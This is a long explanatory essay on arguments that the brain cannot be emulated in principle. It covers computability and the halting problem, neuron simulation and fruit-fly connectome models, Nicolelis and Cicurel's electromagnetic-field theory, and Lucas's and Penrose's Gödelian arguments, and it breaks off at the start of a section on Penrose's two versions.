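# Arguments that the brain cannot be emulated in principle: Nicolelis, Penrose and others

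## What "not computable" means, and why most researchers think neural activity is computable

Whole brain emulation means copying a brain into software. Researchers would map the brain's cells and connections, and a computer would calculate how the cells interact, in enough detail for the simulated brain to behave as the original might have. Most debate about it concerns scanning methods, computing power and cost. A minority of scientists hold that no digital computer could ever emulate a brain, because something in the brain is not computable. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that no computer can match human mathematical understanding. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff trace this understanding to quantum events in microtubules, protein filaments inside neurons. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist who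 works on brain–machine interfaces, and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argued in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015) that no digital machine can reproduce what the brain's electromagnetic fields do.

"Not computable" is a technical term with a much stronger meaning than "too hard for today's computers". A problem that would take all the computers on Earth a trillion years to solve is still computable.

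### Turing machines and the halting problem

The definition rests on an imaginary device that the British mathematician Alan Turing introduced in 1936. *The Broad Conception of Computation*, by the philosopher Copeland, describes a Turing machine as having a head that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one symbol to a square. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. Each instruction in its program has the same form: if the machine is in state n and the head is over symbol x, write symbol y, go into state m, and then move one square left, move one square right, or halt. The tape never runs out. Despite this simplicity, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a supercomputer can. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can run any program written on its tape.

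A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, prints the right output and halts. The number π is computable because a machine can print as many of its digits as anyone wants. Most real numbers are not computable, because programs are finite strings and can all be listed in order, while Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain every real number.

The standard example of a function that no Turing machine can compute is the one that determines whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this, always correctly printing "halts" or "runs forever". Someone could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to get the verdict on P running with its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs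 forever". If D is run on its own text and stops, H must have printed "runs forever". If D never stops, H must have printed "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

A second computer can copy D step by step for a billion steps, but no program can determine, for every program, whether it will *ever* stop. A system can therefore be easy to simulate over any finite stretch of time even if some questions about its endless future are uncomputable. An argument against emulation has to show that something the brain actually does is uncomputable, not just that someone could ask an uncomputable question about it.

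### Two theses under one name

Turing's 1936 claim was about what a person can compute by following instructions. Logicians call a list of instructions an "effective procedure" if a clerk could follow it with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can compute anything for which an effective procedure exists, and hardly anyone disputes it.

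Copeland objects that cognitive scientists and philosophers routinely replace this thesis with the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can, and then credit that claim to Turing. Neither Turing nor Church made it. The version that matters for brains is the physical Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. This is a claim about nature, and it could be false. Copeland argues that nothing known rules out a machine that computes more than a Turing machine (a hypercomputer), or the possibility that the brain is one.

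In one of his examples, an ordinary Turing machine receives the endless digits of two real numbers and prints their sum. If the sum is uncomputable, the machine prints digits that no Turing machine with a finite input could print. The machine only adds digits, so the uncomputability comes from its input. A brain that could do more than any Turing machine would likewise need either uncomputable quantities to work on or some basic operation that no Turing machine can perform. Nicolelis and Cicurel appeal to analog quantities of unlimited precision, and Penrose appeals to a law of physics that has not yet been formulated.

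### Activity, behaviour and consciousness

People on both sides often conflate three claims about a computer and a brain: that the computer can simulate the brain's activity (its voltages and spikes), that it can match the brain's behaviour, and that it would be conscious.

A model can match a person's behaviour, up to a point, without reproducing the brain activity behind it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The report therefore uses "emulation" only for models that reproduce the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model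 that only matches outputs a "simulation".

The philosopher John Searle accepted that brain activity can be simulated but rejected machine consciousness. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he took it as obvious that a computer can simulate the brain's operations in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market, and equally obvious that the mind is not a program. His reason is the Chinese Room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese carries out by hand all the steps of a program for understanding Chinese, and still doesn't understand a word. Following rules for symbols doesn't give the symbols meaning. Searle also denied that the brain is a digital computer, because 0s and 1s are labels that observers assign to a physical system. Under some description, he said, the wall behind him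 was running the WordStar word processor. None of this counts against emulation, since forecasters routinely simulate storms, which aren't digital computers either.

However, Searle's argument that the brain can be simulated assumes what Penrose and Nicolelis dispute. He derived it from Church's thesis, which covers anything with "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps", and they question whether the brain's operations have one. The thesis is about what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper, so it can't settle that question. Answering it requires evidence about what neurons do.

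### How a computer steps a neuron forward

Most researchers in the field accept that neural activity is computable. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists regard human emulation as "a matter of when, not if", though probably decades off. This is the institute's impression of its own field, not a poll, but the reasoning behind it is simple enough to check.

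In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical spike in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The main one is a piece of bookkeeping for electric charge:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - g_L\,(V-E_L)$$

V is the voltage across the cell membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current that comes in from outside. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and track how far the membrane's channels are open. Each has its own short equation, and its rate of change depends on V. The present values of V, m, h and n, together with the incoming current, therefore determine how fast all four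 are changing. Huxley worked out the first solutions on a hand-cranked calculator, following an effective procedure in the literal sense.

A computer does the same thing in small steps. Suppose a steady current pushes the voltage of the simplest membrane, with only a leak and a time constant of 10 ms, from rest towards a level 10 mV higher. The voltage changes at a rate equal to the remaining distance divided by the time constant, so it starts rising at 10/10 = 1 mV per millisecond. If the computer treats this rate as constant over a 0.1 ms step, it calculates a rise of 0.1 mV. The exact rise is 10 × (1 − e^(−0.01)), or 0.0995 mV, so the error is about 0.0005 mV.

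Errors build up over many steps, but they stay small. After a hundred steps (10 ms), the simple method gives 6.340 mV where the exact value is 6.321 mV. Halving the step length roughly halves this error, and using more, shorter steps can make it as small as desired, which is all that "computable to any desired precision" requires. The accumulated error of 0.019 mV is already far smaller than the jitter in a real neuron's voltage, which is something like a few tenths of a millivolt in a quiet slice of tissue and a few millivolts in a living cortex under constant input from other cells.

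Because neurons have thresholds, a tiny error in a simulation may decide whether a cell fires now or a moment later. In a large network, the difference can spread until the simulated brain and the real one are doing different things. This is a fair objection to the idea that a simulation could predict a particular brain's exact future for long. But noise in the living brain has the same effect, so a real brain that was rewound and run again with fresh noise would not repeat itself either. An emulation therefore has to behave as the brain might have behaved, without having to match one particular run.

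The same point applies to chance events. Ion channels open and close at random, and a synapse sometimes fails to release its transmitter. A simulation need not predict these events, only reproduce their probabilities. If a synapse releases transmitter 30% of the time, the program can use random numbers to make the simulated synapse do the same. An endless series of truly random coin tosses is almost certain to be uncomputable, so a noisy brain does produce something that no Turing machine could print. But this gives the brain no extra ability. Karel de Leeuw, Claude Shannon and two colleagues proved in 1956 that a Turing machine with a supply of fair coin tosses still cannot reliably compute any function that an ordinary one can't.

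All of this assumes that equations of this general kind capture everything that matters in a neuron. Researchers have to test that assumption by building the model and comparing it with an animal, because no calculation can show that it is true.

### The fruit-fly model

The most informative comparison so far comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain, with about 50 million synaptic connections, from its connectome, the map of which neuron connects to which. The model neurons are much simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's. Each one leaks towards a resting voltage of −52 mV, adds up its inputs, fires when it reaches −45 mV, and resets. All the neurons have the same electrical constants. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a single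 value shared by all connections, made positive or negative depending on the transmitter. That value was the only number the team tuned. To simulate the taste of sugar, they made the sugar-sensing neurons spike at random times with a set average rate and averaged the results over 30 runs, which is sampling from a distribution in the sense above.

They then checked the model against living flies, partly with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% agreed with experiment.

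That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy. One large batch of tests covered whether each of 106 cell types makes the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, and most don't. The model got 101 right, but answering "no" every time would have got 92 right. Without that batch the share falls to 84%, which is probably the better figure. Other results are harder to attribute to luck. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated the main feeding motor neuron in only 1 of 100 runs, against 100 of 100 with the real wiring. The model also made the new prediction that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e, which other researchers had linked to attraction to salt, would suppress feeding on weak sugar but fail to block it on strong sugar. Both effects appeared in real flies.

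Shiu and colleagues' model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical junctions between cells, neuropeptides and other slow chemical signals, hunger and other internal states, all spontaneous firing, and electromagnetic fields. Some of its errors appear to result from these omissions. For example, the model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea was irrelevant to feeding. The team then disabled a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, in those cells alone, and this impaired the flies' feeding response just as silencing the cells does. The model's error there seems to come from leaving out ordinary chemistry. The team could only guess at the causes of other errors.

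### Fly, mouse and human since then

This is still well short of an emulation by the standards of Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. At a minimum, they require, among other things, accurate wiring, neurons with several electrical compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of chemical modulation. No model of any animal scores well on all their measures. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, so there is no complete record of brain activity to check a model against. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons.

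Work in 2026 has mostly focused on connecting fly brain models to simulated bodies. In March the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly that walks to food, grooms and eats, and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which a handful of neurons steer the body through controllers that engineers had separately trained to imitate a fly's movements, and the visual input has little effect on what the fly does. Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, posted a critical reply, covered in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Her team attached the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until the worm's network could also control the fly's body, so lifelike movement is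 weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right.

The same caution applies to the many demos that appeared in September, after researchers released the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that drives its legs and wings. Within days, hobbyists had made demos of it playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked at the code and found that most of the demos he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He also points out that a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Computing power, at least, is not an obstacle at this size. The hobbyist project in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) simulates 166,700 simple neurons in steps of 0.1 ms, and takes about 14 ms on a consumer graphics card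 to simulate 20 ms of fly time.

A better test compares activity inside the model with activity inside the animal. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reported on one such model from the Janelia research campus in the United States, which Mason McGill presented in November. His team linked the wiring of the fly's nerve cord to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory hairs and receptors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands down from the brain showed patterns like those in live flies making similar movements. Stimulating those neurons also made the virtual fly turn. Brunton's warning still applies, because machine learning filled in much of what the wiring map lacks, but a model is less likely to match a fly's neural activity by accident than to match its leg movements.

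How far this applies to a human brain is a separate question. Researchers have run simulations of roughly human size on large computers, but with simplified neurons and without a map of real human wiring. These simulations show that computers can handle calculations on that scale, but not that the calculations are the right ones. Nobody has a complete wiring map of a human brain. The largest piece of human cortex mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

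The fly results do not rule out an uncomputable process in the brain, and modelling more neurons would not change that. Penrose could accept all of these results, because his argument is about proving theorems and the fly model predicts simpler behaviour, such as extending the proboscis towards sugar. The model is right 84% of the time, and an uncomputable process could contribute to the remaining errors, as could neuropeptides. If the errors stopped shrinking once biologists had added all the known chemistry, that would be evidence that something else was involved, but nobody is near that point in any animal. For now, the fly results make computability the natural starting assumption. Someone who rejects it needs to name a physical process in the brain, show that no Turing machine can simulate it, and show that its effects on behaviour are large enough to survive the noise.

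## Nicolelis and Cicurel: the argument from the brain's electromagnetic fields

Nicolelis and Cicurel base their argument on the electromagnetic fields that neurons produce when they fire. Nicolelis is known for recording from many neurons at once and turning the signals into commands for machines. An exoskeleton from his project let a paraplegic man take the opening kick of the 2014 World Cup. Cicurel, according to Pacífico and Dantas's (2023) review of the pair's book, helped found the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering.

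*The Relativistic Brain* was aimed mainly at the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the neuroscientist Henry Markram. Kurzweil had forecast that people would upload their minds to computers within a few decades. Markram had won about a billion euros of European funding for the Human Brain Project, which set out in 2013 to model the brain in a supercomputer and ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. The Nicolelis Lab's summary of the book describes the belief that digital machines can emulate all human behaviour as one of the greatest threats to human culture and freedom.

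### How the theory works

A spike is a movement of charged ions, and moving charges create electric and magnetic fields. Neuroscientists have mostly treated these fields as a by-product, useful for recording brain waves from the scalp but irrelevant to what the brain does. In the relativistic brain theory, they are part of how the brain works. Neurons fire all-or-nothing spikes, which are the roughly digital part of the system, and their currents add up to an analog field that extends across large parts of the brain. Nicolelis gives a special role to the long fibre bundles of the white matter, which he calls "biological solenoids", after the wire coils in electromagnets. The field shifts the voltage of the neurons inside it and so changes which of them fire next, and the new spikes change the field. As Pacífico and Dantas describe the theory, this hybrid system produces everything from pain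 to the sense of self, and its analog fields are not computable.

Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, mentions 23 predictions that the two men offered as ways to falsify their theory. A blogger's summary, *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), gives two of them: the white-matter coils should stop working in deep sleep, coma and anaesthesia, and animals with more complex brains should have more white matter. Neither would distinguish the theory from its rivals. White matter carries signals between brain regions, so even on the ordinary view a bigger brain needs more of it, and unconsciousness disrupts those signals.

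### How strongly fields act on neurons

Electric fields do feed back on neurons, at least in slices of brain tissue. In 2010 Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick found that fields as weak as those in a living brain could speed up and synchronise the slow rhythm of ferret cortex slices. A year later Costas Anastassiou and colleagues measured the effect on single cells in rat cortex. The fields changed a resting neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a neuron typically needs a rise of 10 or 20 millivolts to fire. But they did influence the timing of spikes in cells that were already firing, especially when the field changed slowly. In 2019 Dominique Durand's group reported that slow waves in mouse hippocampus could cross a complete cut in the tissue if the two cut faces were close together.

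So electric fields can slightly shift when neurons fire, and in some conditions carry activity across a small gap. Nobody has shown that thought depends mainly on them. The case for magnetic fields is much weaker. In a chapter title of his later book *The True Creator of Everything* (2020), published in Portugal as *O Verdadeiro Criador de Tudo* (2024), Nicolelis claims that everything comes down to one picotesla of magnetic power. House wiring commonly exposes people to alternating magnetic fields of tens of thousands of picotesla, with no noticeable effect on their thinking.

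Even a strong field effect would not make the brain uncomputable, because a computer can calculate the fields too. At the frequencies of brain activity, the electrical potential φ at a point **r** in uniform tissue is a sum over the currents that flow out of the cells:

$$\phi(\mathbf r)=\frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_n \frac{I_n}{|\mathbf r-\mathbf r_n|}$$

Here I_n is the current leaving the membrane at position **r**_n, and σ is the conductivity of the tissue, about 0.3 siemens per metre. A current of one nanoampere produces about 5 microvolts at a distance of 50 micrometres. A simulation that steps neurons forward already has these currents. At each step it can add up their contributions and let the resulting field shift each neuron's voltage. Fröhlich and McCormick did something close to this with a slice of living tissue, using equipment that calculated a feedback field from the slice's activity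 and applied it in real time. Shiu's fly model leaves fields out, but its successors could include them.

### Analog quantities and unlimited precision

Nicolelis's answer is that digital processes "can approximate, but they cannot emulate analog processes", as he said in an interview for The Mind of the Universe, a documentary series. On this view, a field has a continuous value at every point, but a computer stores only a finite number of digits, and the information lost in rounding matters.

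The history of analog computers gives some reason to doubt this argument. These machines solved equations with continuously varying voltages. The computer scientist Valdemar Setzer points out in his commentary on a Nicolelis interview, *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (2023), that they disappeared because digital computers could simulate them far more precisely. Setzer does not advocate the idea of machine minds, and he doubts that the brain produces thought at all.

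However, one mathematical result supports Nicolelis. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and clips the total to between 0 and 1. Such a network has the same power as a Turing machine if all its weights are rational numbers, but a single suitable irrational weight lets it compute things that no Turing machine can.

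The digits of that weight can store an infinite list of answers. Suppose the nth digit is 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it never does. The network can then solve the halting problem by shifting the digits out one at a time until it reaches the nth. (Siegelmann and Sontag's actual encoding uses only even digits in base 9, so that the network never has to tell apart two almost equal numbers.) All the extra power comes from the weight, much as it came from the input in Copeland's adding machine. Nobody has suggested how a growing brain could acquire such a weight. A random weight would also be uncomputable, but its digits wouldn't show which programs halt.

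Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that, for a computation of T steps, the network gives exactly the same outputs if each weight is cut off after a number of digits proportional to T. This counts against Nicolelis, because it means a digital machine could match the network for a whole human lifetime. A hundred years in millisecond steps is about 3 trillion steps, so the number of digits needed is large but finite. Siegelmann's *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003) still presents networks of this general kind as a natural model of neural computing that goes beyond Turing machines. That is true in the model, but only if the machine can keep using further digits without end.

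Noise makes this impossible. In Siegelmann and Sontag's proof, the error the network can tolerate shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If each step can magnify an error tenfold, every extra step needs one more correct decimal digit. A neuron's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts and jitters by a few tenths of a millivolt even in quiet tissue, so it has two or three reliable digits. Averaging over all the brain's 86 billion neurons would add between five and six more if the noise in each were independent. The total would be about eight digits, half of what an ordinary laptop keeps for each number.

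Maass and Orponen proved this as a theorem in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. They allowed arbitrary real weights and unlimited time, and required only that the network answer correctly with some fixed probability above one half. With any reasonable kind of analog noise, however small, the network can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape. Such a machine cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances. The network is this limited because noise blurs neighbouring states together, leaving only finitely many that the system can reliably tell apart. The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons. Maass and Sontag showed that with Gaussian noise, a network cannot reliably remember whether an arbitrarily long input began with a 0, because the noise eventually wipes out any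 memory.

This removes the advantage that analog hardware was supposed to have, though it doesn't make brains weaker than laptops, which also have finite memories and are, strictly speaking, finite automata. Some of what physiologists call noise may well be a signal. But a defender of the theory would have to find that signal and show that it carries uncomputable information, and no one has done either.

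### The wave that no Turing machine can compute

Fields obey differential equations, and a famous result seems to show that even a simple differential equation can have an uncomputable solution. In the early 1980s, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a three-dimensional wave whose height is a computable function at time 0 but a continuous, uncomputable function at time 1 (summarised in Weihrauch 2000, *non-computable waves*).

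The simplest case shows where the uncomputability comes from. Take a wave that starts at rest, travels at speed 1 and looks the same in every direction from a centre. If f(r) is its starting height at distance r, its height at the centre at time t is

$$u(0,t)=f(t)+t\,f'(t)$$

The second term is the slope of the starting wave. A ripple only 0.001 high can have a slope of 1 if it is narrow enough, so focusing can turn it into a large peak. Some functions have computable heights but uncomputable slopes, because they contain ever finer ripples and no program can compute in advance how much the next ones will affect the slope. Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*, trace a similar problem in the equations for electrical circuits to the same cause.

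Klaus Weihrauch asked whether anyone could use Pour-El and Richards's wave to build a "wave computer" that beats a Turing machine. He and Ning Zhong concluded that it probably would not help. They proved that a program can compute the later wave to any precision if its description of the starting wave includes the slopes as well as the heights. nLab's *computable physics* describes their argument that the right way to think about computability in physics is in terms of a machine that receives better and better approximations to the starting state and returns better and better approximations to the result. To exploit Pour-El and Richards's wave, an engineer would have to shape infinitely fine ripples exactly. The brain is an unpromising place to look for such ripples because its tissue is made of atoms and full of thermal noise. Its fields also vary so slowly that their wavelengths are far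 longer than the head is wide, so they don't focus as that wave does.

### Gödelian information

Nicolelis and Cicurel make a separate argument about meaning. The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is based on how much a message narrows down the possibilities. Drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack gives 5.7 bits, regardless of what the card means to anyone. Nicolelis and Cicurel hold that brains also use Gödelian information, which is meaningful, embodied in living tissue and impossible to reduce to bits. They named it after Gödel, whose theorem is the basis of Penrose's argument.

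Nicolelis and Cicurel have a point about Shannon's measure, which deliberately leaves out meaning. And meaning does have physical effects. For example, if a doctor tells a patient that a sugar pill is a painkiller, the pill can relieve pain. But they define Gödelian information mostly by what it is not. To test the idea, an experimenter would need a way to measure Gödelian information, or at least a task that only a system with it can do, and the definition provides neither.

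If Gödelian information changes what a person says or does, it has to change when neurons fire or how muscles contract, and instruments can record those changes digitally. An emulation that got the firing right would then reproduce its effects, including the relief from the sugar pill. If Gödelian information changes neither firing nor muscle contraction, it may matter for consciousness, but it can't prevent a computer from matching the brain's activity and behaviour.

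In the 2023 newspaper interview that Setzer reproduces, Nicolelis said that his brain-to-brain experiments had exchanged motor commands, which suit digital logic, and that nobody would ever swap feelings or read a mind this way. His experiments do show that bits can carry enough of a motor command to move a robot arm. His theory rules out by definition that bits can carry a feeling, but no experiment has yet tested this.

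### Unsolvable by formula, unpredictable and uncomputable

In interviews, Nicolelis relies at least as much on a third argument, that the brain is unpredictable, always changing and the product of an evolution that could never be repeated. He told the journalist Kathleen Miles in 2015 that people misuse the Church–Turing thesis when they apply it to nature, which is also Copeland's view. He then described non-computable functions as "things that cannot be solved analytically" and compared the brain to the weather and the stock market.

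This conflates having no analytical solution with being impossible to compute. Solving a problem analytically means finding a formula for the answer. No ordinary formula gives the solution to cos x = x, but anyone can get 0.739085 by repeatedly pressing a calculator's cosine key. The classic physical example is the three-body problem of predicting how three masses move under each other's gravity. It has no general closed-form solution, but Newton's laws give each body's acceleration from the positions of the other two, so a computer can calculate their motion in small time steps. Space agencies plan missions this way, and computers simulate the voltage of a neuron with the same method.

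Long-range prediction is harder, because planetary orbits are chaotic and tiny differences grow. In 2009 the astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next 5 billion years of the solar system 2,501 times, shifting Mercury's starting orbit by less than a millimetre from one run to the next. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so stretched that it could collide with another planet. We can't tell from the simulations which future our solar system will have, but we can learn how solar systems like ours behave and how often each outcome occurs.

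Emulation needs the second kind of knowledge. Nicolelis told Miles, "You cannot predict what I am going to search tomorrow," and he is probably right. But an emulation of him would only have to make the sort of searches that he might have made.

Nicolelis also argues from plasticity that a brain constantly rewires itself and has no separate software, whereas a digital machine needs code. In September 2026 he told a conference in São Paulo that everything the brain comes into contact with alters its microscopic structure, according to Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026). This is good reason to think that a fixed wiring map isn't enough, and Zanichelli and colleagues likewise require connections that grow and disappear. But a program can store the strength of each connection as a number and change it at every step, which is how artificial neural networks learn. An emulation's program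 would describe how brain tissue behaves, so the brain wouldn't need to contain any software.

Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) proved that networks with changing connections can compute more than Turing machines, even if each connection only switches between two values. But their proof doesn't restrict how the connections change, so the sequence of changes can be uncomputable and act as another infinite list of answers. If the changes follow a rule that a program can calculate, perhaps with some randomness, the networks can't compute more than Turing machines.

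### Copying a brain without repeating its evolution

If evolution started over, Nicolelis told Miles, humans would not appear a second time. He concluded that nobody can reverse-engineer a thing that nobody built. The first claim is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because copying a structure doesn't require repeating its history. In 2005 researchers rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from its genetic sequence, which they had pieced together from preserved tissue. Shiu's team likewise worked from the wiring of an adult fly. Neither group had to rerun the evolution that produced what it studied, which for the fly took hundreds of millions of years. A brain is vastly harder to copy than a virus, but the difficulty is in measuring its present state.

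In the documentary interview, Nicolelis also appeals to a principle that no biological system can produce anything more complex than itself. He gives no proof, and even if the principle is true, an emulation would only have to be as complex as a brain.

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more careful argument from complexity in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that the brain is a complex system with no fixed set of parts and no fixed rules of interaction. It constantly takes in energy, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and it never settles into a pattern that could be learned from its past. In their view, scientists therefore can't write equations that capture the whole system, and machine learning can't solve the problem because past data don't represent what the system will do next. They conclude that no computer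 can run a human mind, because a computer can run only what someone has expressed mathematically.

The computer scientist William Rapaport replied in 2024 that this shows, at most, that the task is impossible in practice with today's mathematics. He added that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that it is logically impossible or that no better theory could exist, and that a model may not have to be perfect to be intelligent. He seems right about this. Hodgkin and Huxley's equation also described only a patch of membrane, and an emulation would calculate the behaviour of the whole brain from a very large number of such patches. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the patches themselves change in ways that no one can write down. Biologists surely have not yet described all of these changes, and whether they can find the rules is an open empirical question. Failing to find them would not make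 the process uncomputable.

### Metaphor, irony and Nicolelis's position in 2026

In the 2015 interview, Nicolelis made one prediction that can now be checked. He told Miles that text composed by a computer would have no subtleties, metaphors or second meanings, and so no irony. He counted such things among the "non-computable behaviors that make us human".

The forecast was wrong. By 2023 Setzer was saying that ChatGPT and similar systems wrote so perfectly that only people with an excellent command of the language could match them, and that no computer scientist would have thought this possible ten years earlier. In 2024 Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz asked people to rate satirical headlines, which consist almost entirely of irony. ChatGPT's headlines scored about as well as those from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper with professional writers. In another experiment that year, Brian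 Porter and Edouard Machery found that readers couldn't reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets and on average rated them higher. Both experiments used GPT-3.5, now several generations old.

A language model's jokes show that a Turing machine can write metaphor and irony, so anyone looking for uncomputable behaviour needs another example. This leaves open whether a brain can be emulated, since a language model is not an emulation of anyone's brain.

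Nicolelis still held this view in August 2026. In Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), he called the idea of reproducing the brain and mind in digital systems a "great illusion" that had survived for 80 years, and maintained that AI companies know they are not dealing with intelligence. His reason, given in the 2023 interview, was that intelligence is a product of natural selection, so algorithms are not intelligent "by definition". On that definition, an emulated brain would not be intelligent either, even if it behaved exactly like the original.

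## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Unlike Nicolelis, who starts from measurements of living tissue, Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem, a result in logic that he learned as a graduate student in Cambridge in the early 1950s. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (1996), a long reply to his critics, he recalls that he had been close to believing in machine minds until the theorem changed his view. Most philosophers and logicians find his argument unconvincing, but they disagree about where it goes wrong.

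### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check any proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, gives the first incompleteness theorem in its modern form. Let F be any formal system that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Then there is a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), such that:

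- if F is consistent, F does not prove G(F);
- if F is ω-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G(F) either.

ω-consistency is a stronger demand. It means that F never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for 0, 1, 2 and every other number separately, that it doesn't. Penrose's argument needs only the part about plain consistency, according to Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*.

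To build G(F), Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can express the relation Proof_F(x, y), meaning that y is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code x. He then took a formula with a blank in it: "no number codes a proof of the sentence you get by filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own code". Filling this blank with the formula's own code produces a sentence about itself. If g is the code of that sentence, it is equivalent to

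$$\forall y\;\neg\,\mathrm{Proof}_F(g,y)$$

So G(F) is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F did prove it, some number n would code the proof. F can carry out any finite check, so it would also prove that n codes a proof of G(F). That contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore never proves G(F), which makes G(F) true.

G(F) amounts to the claim that a program that searches for a proof of G(F) never halts. Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for any claim that a given program never halts. F is strong enough to reproduce the reasoning above, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then prove G(F) as well.

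### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that the theorem shows that people are not machines. Any machine that produces mathematical statements corresponds to some formal system F. The machine cannot produce G(F), but a person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(F) is true. Lucas concluded that the person is not that machine, and that the same reasoning applies to every other machine.

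But Gödel's proof shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove this conditional statement too. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier argument of the same kind. To conclude that G(F) is true, Lucas has to know that F is consistent, which can be very hard. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. That system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so in 2018 nobody knew whether it was consistent. Someone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, because he set out to prove that they have an uncomputable ability.

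He also can't just assert G(F) for every machine he is shown. Writing out G(F) is mechanical, so a program could follow the same policy, and Cheng gives a short proof that its assertions would contradict each other. If they were all consistent, the program that prints them would be a consistent machine, and the policy would produce a sentence that this program never prints. That is impossible, because the program prints everything the policy produces.

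Lucas could proceed more carefully. He could start from a system he trusts, add its Gödel sentence as a new axiom, then add the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. A program can do this too, even through infinitely many rounds. Turing showed in 1939 that continuing through suitable infinite stages eventually yields every true P-sentence. Feferman notes that no program can specify in advance how to continue through all the stages. But nobody has shown that people can do it either.

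### Penrose's two versions

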